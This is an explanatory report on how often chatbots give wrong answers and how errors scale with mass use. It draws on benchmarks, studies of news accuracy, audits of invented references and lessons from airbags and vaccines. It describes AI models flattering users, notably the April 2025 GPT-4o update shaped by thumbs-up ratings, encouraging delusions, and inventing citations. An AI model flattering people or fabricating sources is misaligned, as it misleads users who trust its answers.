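The error rate doubled from o1 to the next generation, o3, even though o3 was the stronger model on most tasks. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false. The gap between o3 and o4-mini, which belong to the same generation, is mainly due to size. As is usual, the smaller model, o4-mini, has the higher error rate, because it holds fewer facts about people.

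The reversal from o1 to o3 resembles the finding in the 2024 *Nature* study that newer models avoided fewer questions and so gave more wrong answers. The reversal doesn't mean that reasoning itself causes hallucinations. In HalluHard, reasoning lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 72% to 65% and GPT-5.2's from 59% to 54%. DeepSeek's model had about the same rate without reasoning (76%) as with it (77%).

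Giving the same model more reasoning doesn't always reduce its error rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at 45–46% throughout, but it cited 1,073 different sources at the high setting and 734 at the low one. A longer answer with the same error rate contains more false claims as well as more true ones, so a lawyer who asked for a more thorough reply would have had more errors to find.

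The rise on PersonQA did not become a trend. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison on SimpleQA, a small GPT-5 model gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, mostly because it guessed less. The next round of post-training can make a model more or less willing to guess.

### Developers' figures and the claim that hallucination is over

Companies publish their own error rates in *system cards*, reports that accompany a new model and describe its tests. These rates can differ greatly from those found by outside researchers. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 for a hallucination rate of around 1% on the LongFact test, without web browsing. In HalluHard, GPT-5 without search had a rate of 65% or 72%, depending on whether it used reasoning.

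Both figures can be right. LongFact tests long answers about subjects that the web covers thoroughly, and it scores whether the claims are true. HalluHard tests obscure details and also requires an accurate citation for each claim. A student who asks about the French Revolution will see an error rate closer to the first figure, while a specialist who wants the exact wording of a little-known guideline will see one closer to the second. Developers also choose which tests to report in a system card. The percentages are useful for comparing two models on the same test, but users can't infer from them how often their own questions will get wrong answers.

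The newest models rarely cite nonexistent papers, and models that can search the web rarely make up answers to short factual questions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has claimed more broadly that models no longer hallucinate. His company sells the chips that most of them run on, so he has an interest in people believing it.

Factual errors have not faded in general. On the HalluHard test, the best system got about 30% of its claims wrong even with web search. The test used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but Queen and Zou's more recent retest found that falsehoods about specialist subjects had only weakened, not disappeared. Even the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' November 2026 results answered more than a fifth of the questions incorrectly.

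Huang's claim also treats errors with different trends as one group. The trends in the table below come from the studies above. The reasons are the most plausible explanations, but few have been tested directly.

| Error | Trend | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting letters, wrong arithmetic in unusual bases | Mostly gone in newer models | A program can check the answer, and a model can write out the steps |
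| References to nonexistent works | Rare in the newest models | Titles appear in many places, and search can confirm them |
| Real source cited for something it doesn't support | Still common in 2025 models, even with search | The detail is in the full text, which the model may not open |
| False details about obscure subjects | Weaker in newer models, but not gone | Few mentions in the training text, and a reward for guessing |
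| Invention on impossible requests | Much rarer in larger models | A capable model can work out that the request can't be met |
| Plausible names of unpublished packages | Weaker in newer models, hardly better in larger ones | The name looks normal, so only a lookup can expose it |
| Worse results when a task is spread over several messages | Slightly weaker in newer models | Most training and testing supplies the whole task at once |
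| Giving up a right answer when challenged | Mostly gone in newer models | Training can reward the right answer |
| Praise that follows the user's taste | Stronger in newer models | People like agreement, and no program can check a compliment |
| Preference for the model's own text | Stronger in newer models | Perhaps because models help to grade and train other models |
| Uneven "random" numbers | Stronger in newer models | Post-training concentrates probability on a few answers |
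| Stray mentions of goblins | Passed from GPT-5.1 through to GPT-5.5 | Reused training material, and no penalty in tests of accuracy |

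## What use by hundreds of millions of people does to errors

Tests of the newest models don't show how many wrong answers people receive, because many people use older or cheaper models, and they ask questions that no tester wrote. Mass use removes some faults in the way some supporters of wide release argue it will, with hundreds of millions of people finding faults and the developer then fixing them. It leaves other faults untouched, and in April 2025 it made one worse.

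### How wide use can remove errors

Wide use often exposes rare faults, but only after they have reached users. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in a million (an invented number). A company that runs 10,000 test conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. After a billion conversations with the public, about a thousand people will have received such a reply, and somebody will probably have complained.

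Users also supply data. ChatGPT users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Records of conversations also show developers what people want help with, which may be quite different from what the benchmarks cover.

Commercial pressure reduces errors most where customers can tell that an answer is wrong. A programmer whose code won't run knows it at once and may switch to a rival product. Someone who gets an out-of-date figure for a state benefit may never find out and so have no reason to switch.

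Developers can also patch a chatbot quickly, because it runs on their own computers and a new version reaches every user at once. OpenAI took 24 hours to replace a faulty version of GPT-4o, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. Patches for single false statements are less dependable. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months, many about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some disappeared after the charity published a fact check, but others persisted. Where an answer improved, the chatbot may just have found the fact check by searching the web, which wouldn't help with the next false claim.

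Users can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 plausible ones, and users report 30 of the obvious ones but only one of the plausible ones. A developer who works from those reports will spend nearly all their effort on the obvious mistakes. The error rate will fall, but most of the remaining errors will be plausible ones that users miss.

### The update that learned to flatter

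On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Two days later, after users complained, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company was working on the problem. By 29 April, free users had the previous version back and paying users were due to get it the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

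The fault came partly from users' ratings. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies in different ways, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The scores and weights here are invented:

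| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

At the lower weight, training favours the candid reply. Once ratings count for more than 40% of the total, it favours the flattering one, even though both signals still score each reply as before. OpenAI thinks that several changes in the update, including those to memory and data freshness, each looked beneficial alone but may together have shifted the model towards flattery.

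OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had asked its testers to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about flattery. Some of them still felt the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and OpenAI launched it. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that the launch was "the wrong call".

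Users rate a reply when they read it, and praise for a bad business plan is pleasant to read. When the business fails months later, nobody goes back to change the rating. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to measure.

OpenAI had also not expected so many people to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It wrote that it had seen less of this a year earlier and that such use had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery that does little harm to someone who has written a limerick may do great harm to someone who wants to stop taking a prescribed drug.

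Public feedback was still useful in this case, since complaints got the update withdrawn within days. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, and one compliment may be deserved, but people who posted their conversations online could see that the model was complimenting everybody.

Later versions flattered less, at least in some settings. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, encouragement of delusions, dramatic escalation and bad advice. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely disagreed. The retest of fifty published findings suggests that praise tailored to the user's tastes has increased since.

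### The models that people actually use

Kirgis and colleagues also found that outside tests may not measure what the public gets. Most researchers reach a model through its API, a connection meant for other software, because they can automate the questions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. When the researchers tested the same API address again two months later, they found the opposite pattern of behaviour. Developers can change a model without changing its name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) notes that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by May 2025.

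Many people also use weaker models than the ones that get news coverage. Saturn, a British firm that sells AI tools to financial advisers, asked 17 current models 121 questions about money, five times each. Free models gave failing answers 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). The best model, a paid version of Claude Opus 5, still failed 39% of the time.

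Those failure rates look worse than they are, because Saturn required every relevant figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures were incomplete answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. Saturn's customers compete with free chatbots, so the firm has an interest in finding that they fail. Strict marking and this interest are less likely to explain the gap between free and paid models, because Saturn marked both the same way.

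Improving a flagship model does little to lower the average error rate across all answers if few people use it. Suppose 90% of answers come from a free model that is wrong 10% of the time, and the rest from a paid model that is wrong 4% of the time. The overall error rate is 9.4%. Halving the paid model's error rate would lower the overall rate only to 9.2%.

Smaller, cheaper models aren't worse at everything. When the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested models on questions about public services, smaller ones often gave results comparable to those of large commercial models, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. When the answer is on a government web page, finding that page may matter more than the size of the model.

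### The error rate has to outrun the number of users

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, 800 million by October of that year and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If each person asks the same number of questions, the weekly count of wrong answers stays level only if

$$\frac{\text{new error rate}}{\text{old error rate}}=\frac{500}{1200}\approx 0.42$$

so the error rate had to fall by about 58% in 18 months. If each person also asked 20% more questions, it had to fall by about 65%.

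Some kinds of error have fallen that fast. On SimpleQA, a small GPT-5 model gave about 65% fewer wrong answers than o4-mini. Errors on obscure subjects have fallen more slowly. OpenAI doesn't publish an error rate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so nobody outside the company can say whether the total number of errors has risen or fallen. There are probably fewer miscounted letters now, but more wrong answers to some harder kinds of question.

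The number of errors can rise without leaving people worse off. Suppose the error rate halves from 10% to 5% while use grows from 100 answers to 240. Wrong answers rise from 10 to 12, but right answers rise from 90 to 228. The effect on people also depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. People who search the web also come away with mistakes, and *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned about as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web themselves.

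### From wrong answers to harm

The expected harm from wrong answers depends on four quantities:

$$\text{harm}=\text{answers}\times\text{error rate}\times\text{share undetected}\times\text{severity}$$

The share undetected is the proportion of errors that the user doesn't notice before acting on them, and severity is the average damage such an error does. In this table all the numbers are invented, and one unit of severity is the damage done by an average undetected error at the start:

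| Situation | Answers per week | Error rate | Share undetected | Severity | Harm (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 billion | 10% | 40% | 1 | 40 |
| More use, lower error rate | 2.4 billion | 4% | 40% | 1 | 38 |
| Errors also harder to notice | 2.4 billion | 4% | 70% | 1 | 67 |
| Questions also more serious | 2.4 billion | 4% | 70% | 1.5 | 101 |
| Doubtful answers now marked | 2.4 billion | 4% | 30% | 1.5 | 43 |

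A 60% fall in the error rate just offsets the growth in use. If people then notice fewer of the errors and ask more serious questions, harm rises to two and a half times its original level. Marking the doubtful answers removes more than half of that harm, even though the errors remain.

Multiplying averages can also underestimate harm if the errors that people miss are the serious ones. Suppose half of all errors are harmless and people spot all of them, while the other half have a severity of 2 and people miss 80% of them. People then miss 40% of all errors, and the average severity is 1, so the formula gives 0.4 units of harm per error. The actual harm is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.8 units per error.

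The share of errors that go undetected will probably rise as chatbots improve, because the crude mistakes that put readers on their guard are disappearing. In May 2026, the American startup Forum AI tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain one, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own AI model to mark the answers, so human readers need to confirm both results.

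Few readers check a chatbot's answer against its source. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The percentages cover all respondents, and only about one in ten uses a chatbot for news each week, so chatbot users probably click through more often than the 4% suggests. Still, readers can stop at a chatbot's answer because it looks complete, whereas with a list of search results they have to open something.

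People who trust an answer have little reason to check it. In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults by the consumer group Which?, about half of those who used AI to search the web trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. One in five always or often relied on AI for medical advice and one in six for financial advice, according to Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*. Wrong answers on these subjects can be harmful and hard for a layperson to recognise.

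### News and public information

The largest field study of chatbots and the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

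The 45% includes answers whose problem was something other than inaccuracy. The most common problem, found in 31% of answers, was poor sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracy affected 20%. Gemini had a sourcing problem in 72% of its answers but was about as accurate as the others. The chatbots were also asked to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the journalists may have been strict because they were judging the use of their employers' work.

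Chatbots did best on simple, stable facts and worst on stories that changed quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Several chatbots named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, including one that gave the date he died in the same answer.

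The BBC had run a similar test on the same four products about six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. This may understate the improvement, because the first test used paid or business versions of three of the products and the second used free ones. The fall in significant inaccuracy, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance, given samples of 362 and 237 answers. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, which is unsurprising since both tests used a version of GPT-4o.

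A drop from 51% to 37% is a relative fall of 27%, so a 38% rise in use would cancel it out. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 60% between March and October 2025.

The chatbots had also almost stopped declining to answer. They declined 3% of the questions in the BBC's first test and 0.5% across the whole of the second study. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, found a much larger drop in its own test of false claims in the news, from 31% of questions declined in August 2024 to none a year later. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that the share of answers containing false information nearly doubled in the same year, to about one in three across ten popular chatbots. If nothing else had changed, chatbots would have been giving false answers to roughly half of the questions they used to decline. NewsGuard links the change to web search,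 which gave chatbots material to base answers on that was not necessarily true.

A Polish readership-research organisation repeated the EBU study and presented its results in January 2026. The results were similar to those from other countries, according to *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026).

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes how staff put the same 22 questions to five leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to rules on voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

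Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none of them repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But some still gave outdated facts, more than a year after the wrong answers about the pope. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025. These examples come from TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the study.

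Another error would have been very hard for a reader to catch. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210, which it got by subtracting the 2,316 July arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer covered an extra day. Most of the other answers gave the official number.

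Repeating questions daily also exposed errors that a single test would miss. When asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others. Full Fact found that right and wrong answers came in the same confident tone, so a user who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is right.

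Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. In tests by Which?, reported by TechRound, a British startup news site, AI Overviews scored 70% for answer quality, compared with 69% for the Gemini chatbot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. The score combines several qualities, so it doesn't mean that 30% of the summaries were false. One question deliberately misstated the yearly limit on a tax-free British savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Savers commonly make such mistakes, and a chatbot that accepts them will often please the user.

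### Invented references in print

Errors that survive are easier to see in scientific papers, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. After auditing biomedical papers, Maxim Topaz and his colleagues examined 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing for a study in the journal *PNAS*. The papers came out between January 2023 and March 2026. A program looked up the 21.6 million references that had a DOI, the standard identifier for a publication. It flagged 1,135 whose titles it could not find, in 619 papers, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

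The share of papers with at least one flagged reference rose steeply:

| Period | Affected papers per 10,000 | Roughly one paper in |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | 15.4 | 650 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 23.0 | 435 |

Two experts checked 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. Just 27 papers contained more than a third of all the flagged references. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) points out that the study can't prove a chatbot invented each reference, since authors also make mistakes. But ordinary carelessness is unlikely to have more than tripled in three years, so chatbots are the most plausible cause of the rise.

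The true number is probably higher, because the program skipped references without a DOI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin 2026), an audit of 111 million references in four large archives, estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Topaz's earlier audit covered a similar number of papers, all biomedical, over three years and flagged only 4,046 citations. A gap that wide must come largely from differences in method and in the archives covered, so the trend is more trustworthy than any of the totals.

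More invented references are appearing in print, even though the newest models seldom produce them in a general literature review. This is partly because of the delay before publication and partly because more authors now use chatbots. Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that authors used to take references from a chatbot in 1% of papers, when half of those references were false, and now do so in 20% of papers, when a tenth are false. Authors would now receive four times as many false references, even though the model's error rate had fallen to a fifth of what it was.

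Authors may also be less likely to catch false references when these are rarer. If half of a chatbot's references are false, an author who checks two has a 75% chance of finding a false one, and will then distrust the whole list. If a tenth are false, the chance is only 19%, so the author is more likely to trust the list and submit the remaining false references to the journal.

The newest models seldom invent references in response to some requests, but they still often do in response to others. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it without web search. Across all the models, 55% of the replies named a paper that didn't exist. For the five models released in 2026, 35% did. Supplying one particular missing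 reference is much harder than naming some well-known works on a topic, and it is close to what an author does after finding a sentence without a citation.

The smallest model from each developer did worst, and one of them, Ministral 3B, invented 98% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, mainly because it declined half of the requests. When it answered, 21% of its references were false. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the list of authors right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the correct first author and made up the rest. Someone who looked up the title would find a real paper and might not check the list of authors.

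Some authors use a chatbot only to format their references and still end up with false ones. In July 2026, *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its two authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of identifiers from PubMed, a medical database, to turn into formatted references, and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references in the published article didn't exist, according to ifeng.com's *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (2026). A database lookup would have produced the references without errors.

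Even experts miss these errors. Topaz began his audits after using a chatbot to polish his own commentary. He knew about hallucinations and checked every citation, but the journal's editor questioned one, and the chatbot had added a paper that didn't exist. He describes the episode in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

Few invented references get corrected after publication. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in the biomedical audit, The Decoder reports, and had retracted two of the 619 in the *PNAS* study. In the biomedical audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers, which is a concern because doctors' guidelines often rely on reviews. Topaz and colleagues found little sign that models learn false references from published papers and repeat them. When a model invented a reference for a passage that had carried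 a false one in print, it nearly always invented a different one.

Invented court cases are harder to count. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings with invented material, which already had hundreds of entries in 2025. But the list includes only inventions that a judge or opposing lawyer noticed and a court then wrote about. The count can therefore rise because lawyers submit more false citations or because courts have started checking for them. It also can't be converted into an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with a chatbot's help.

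Publishers could catch most invented references without relying on anyone to notice them if they ran an automatic check on every manuscript at submission, as Topaz recommends. In his *PNAS* study, the experts couldn't confirm roughly one in seven flags, so an editor would still have to check each one before accusing an author.

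## How airbags and vaccines came to be accepted although they sometimes kill

Airbags and vaccines have done more visible harm than invented references. Both have killed or badly injured people they were meant to protect, and investigators traced many of those cases to the product. Both came into general use, but only after years of counting deaths and injuries, redesigning products and withdrawing some of them.

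### How an airbag injures someone close to it

When a car hits a wall at 30 mph, its front stops at once but the people inside keep moving. An airbag has less than 50 milliseconds to fill before they start to leave their seats. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane 2006), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how sensors detect the sudden loss of speed, a control unit fires a chemical charge, and gas drives the bag out through a cover in the steering wheel or dashboard. Someone who hits the full bag pushes the gas out through its vents and slows down gradually.

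To fill the bag that fast, the gas has to start at a much higher pressure than the full bag needs. Anyone within two or three inches of the cover when the bag opens takes its full force, which can fracture a skull. Infants in rear-facing seats are always that close if they ride in front. Older children without a seat belt slide forward when the driver brakes before a crash, and short drivers often sit near the wheel.

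Many of the crashes in which airbags killed people were minor. In September 1995, an airbag killed a five-month-old girl in California in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph, although her safety seat was properly strapped in. The airbag had worked as designed, so deaths like hers were comparable to the characteristic errors of AI systems.

### Lives saved for each death

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) reports that by 1 January 2009 airbags had saved an estimated 28,244 people and killed 296, including 191 children. NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* gives the corresponding figures for November 1996, when most of the danger to children had only just become known.

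| Date and seat | Lives saved (estimate) | Deaths caused | Saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996, both front seats | 1,664 | 51 | 33 |
| November 1996, passenger side only | 164 | 32 | 5 |
| January 2009, both front seats | 28,244 | 296 | 95 |
| January 2009, passenger side only | 5,117 | 196 | 26 |

The two columns of figures differ in kind. Investigators confirmed each death one by one, and counted only crashes that the person should have survived. Nobody can identify the people saved, so NHTSA estimates their number from how much airbags reduce the risk of death. In simplified form, if $e$ is that reduction,

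$$\text{lives saved}=\text{deaths despite an airbag}\times\frac{e}{1-e}$$

NHTSA estimates that $e$, the share of deaths that airbags prevent, is 11% for all crashes. If 890 people die in seats with airbags, about 1,000 would have died without them, so the airbags saved about 110 lives.

A device that saves more people than it kills can still do more harm than good to one group. Kahane compared deaths in frontal crashes in which the driver had an airbag and a child sat in front. Without a passenger airbag, 270 children and 297 drivers died. With a first-generation passenger airbag, 348 children and 261 drivers died. If the ratio of child to driver deaths had been the same as without the passenger airbag, about 237 children would have died in the second group. The bags therefore raised children's deaths by 47%, or about 111, with a margin of error from 17% to 85%. The risk more than tripled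 for infants and more than doubled for children aged 1 to 5, but it fell by half for those aged 11 and 12.

Early airbags were so forceful partly because they had to stop adults who weren't wearing seat belts, so a child could die from force that designers had added to protect an unbelted adult. NHTSA estimated that such adults made up about 60% of the people airbags had saved by 2009.

### Labels, back seats and weaker bags

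NHTSA had warned parents about rear-facing seats in 1991, and from 1994 it required warning labels in new cars with passenger airbags. But in 1996, 78% of American parents still thought that a child of 8 or under could safely ride in front of an airbag, according to *Special Crash Investigations*, NHTSA's history of the problem. NHTSA calculated that if every car had the airbags of that time and nothing else changed, they would kill 128 children and save 714 older passengers a year.

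Although airbags saved 33 lives for each death they caused, NHTSA strengthened the warning labels and joined carmakers, insurers and safety groups in a campaign to move children to the back seat. By 2002, only 18% of parents thought the front seat was safe for young children. In crash records from three states, the share of children under 4 riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, which suggests that parents acted on this concern. Among children aged 8 to 12, the share fell only from 39% to 35%.

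Carmakers also changed the bags. They had been required to show that a bag would protect an unbelted dummy when the car hit a barrier at 30 mph. In March 1997, NHTSA let them use a test with a more gradual stop, and most 1998 models had weaker or otherwise redesigned bags. An unbelted adult might push through a weaker bag and hit the steering wheel, and NHTSA had thought that deaths among unbelted adults could rise by as much as 16%. Kahane found no significant change for adults, with or without a belt.

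For children the gain was large:

| Type of bag and years | Children killed by airbags per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|
| First generation, 1990–1997 | 887 |
| First generation, 1998–2003 | 353 |
| Redesigned, 1998–2003 | 62 |

The rate fell 60%, from 887 to 353, in cars with the original airbag design, so that drop must come mostly from changes in what families did. The redesign then cut the remaining rate by 83%, bringing the total reduction to 93%.

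In a third change, carmakers began phasing in airbags with the 2003 models that stay off or inflate more gently when sensors detect a child in the seat or someone too close. The total number of people killed by airbags in low- and moderate-speed crashes fell from 52 in 1997 to 20 in 2000 and 1 in 2008, although far more cars had airbags by then. Frontal airbags continued to save lives, 2,790 of them in 2017, according to NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019).

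### Takata's faulty inflators

Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata killed people for a different reason. Their inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can break down over years of heat and humidity. It then burns too violently, and the metal inflator bursts and throws fragments at the person behind the bag. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and knows of at least 400 alleged injuries.

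Takata's defective inflators killed 28 people over more than fifteen years, while airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017 alone. Yet hardly anyone argued that the inflators were worth the risk. The lives saved don't count in their favour, because sound inflators would have saved the same people. With first-generation airbags, the choice at first was between a dangerous airbag and none, so it was relevant to compare the lives they saved with the deaths they caused.

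Regulators therefore ordered a recall, which grew to about 67 million inflators and became the largest car recall in American history. They also punished Takata for concealment. *NHTSA Fines Takata Up to $200 Million* quotes the US transport secretary's complaint that the company had supplied "incomplete, inaccurate and misleading information" for years. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017.

A recall removes a danger only as fast as owners bring in their cars. When the U.S. Department of Transportation expanded the recall of Takata airbag inflators in 2016, it knew of ten deaths. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reports that about 50 million of the 67 million inflators had been repaired or accounted for, which left about 17 million. These became more dangerous as they aged. In May 2023, one killed the owner of a 2003 Dodge pickup, who was riding in the passenger seat. The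 manufacturer had sent six recall notices to the owner's address, according to The Detroit News' *NHTSA confirms 26th US Takata air bag death* (2023).

Carmakers can also act before anybody is hurt. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with a later type of Takata inflator that contains a drying agent. *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026) reports that none of these inflators had burst, but tests had found early signs of decay. Carmakers had no control over a new danger, cheap replacement inflators that were probably imported illegally and fitted after earlier crashes. These had killed 11 people by October 2026, according to *Air bag inflator kills 11th person* (2026). NHTSA banned their import and sale, its first such ban in more than twenty years.

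### Three decisions about vaccines

The United States rejected one rotavirus vaccine but accepted two others that carry a smaller risk of the same injury. It also replaced a polio vaccine that was far less likely to do harm than any of those three.

| Vaccine | Estimated harm | US decision |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield (rotavirus) | 1 or 2 bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants | Withdrawn in 1999 |
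| RotaTeq and Rotarix (rotavirus) | 1 bowel obstruction per 20,000 to 100,000 infants | Recommended from 2006 and 2008 |
| Oral polio vaccine | 1 case of paralysis per 2.4 million doses | Replaced by an injection between 1997 and 2000 |

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s, it killed 20 to 40 American children and put more than 50,000 in hospital each year, according to *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, a notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. RotaShield, a vaccine licensed in August 1998, had prevented almost all such hospital stays in trials. But it sometimes caused *intussusception*, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. Nearly all infants recover if doctors treat them promptly, though some need surgery.

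About 4 million children were born in the United States each year, so vaccinating all of them would have caused 400 to 800 extra obstructions annually. If the vaccine had prevented 50,000 hospital stays a year, it would have prevented about 60 to 125 for each obstruction it caused. Even if one in a hundred of the affected infants had died, the vaccine would have caused 4 to 8 deaths a year and prevented most of the 20 to 40 deaths from rotavirus.

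CDC's advisers nevertheless withdrew their recommendation in October 1999, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives two reasons: intussusception is serious, and people believed that giving sick children fluids by mouth could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. American parents could use this treatment as an imperfect alternative to the vaccine.

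Only a few years earlier, the country had kept passenger airbags even though they were raising the death rate of children in the front seat. It probably gave up RotaShield but kept the airbags because doctors can stop giving a vaccine, while the airbags were already in millions of cars and were saving adults. Parents could also protect a child from an airbag by putting the child in the back seat, but they couldn't make a dose of RotaShield safer.

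The advisers warned that their decision might not suit countries where rotavirus caused more harm. The virus was then killing several hundred thousand young children a year, mostly in poor countries where treatment was harder to get. But the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine, and governments would have found it hard to offer children a product that Americans had rejected. No replacement came into wide use until 2006. The decision was defensible for American infants, but it probably led to the deaths of children in other countries.

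The makers of the next two vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each, large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's. The trials found no such risk, but later monitoring of millions of children found a smaller one. It was between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000, which would mean 40 to 200 extra cases of intussusception a year if every American infant had the vaccine. That is between half and a twentieth of RotaShield's risk, depending on which estimates are right. Health officials kept recommending the vaccines, told parents about the symptoms, and set an upper age for the first dose because the natural risk of intussusception rises during the first months of life. Doctors knew about this risk and had planned for it, which made it easier to accept than one that came as a surprise.

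The United States stopped using the oral polio vaccine because a safer one was available. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which rarely regains the ability to paralyse. The virus can also spread from a vaccinated baby to a parent who changes a nappy. While polio was paralysing thousands of Americans a year, this risk was tiny by comparison. But the country's last outbreak of natural polio was in 1979, and after that the vaccine caused nearly all cases, about eight or nine a year. An injected vaccine made from killed virus can't cause polio. The United States first gave injections before the oral doses and then, from 2000, gave only injections.

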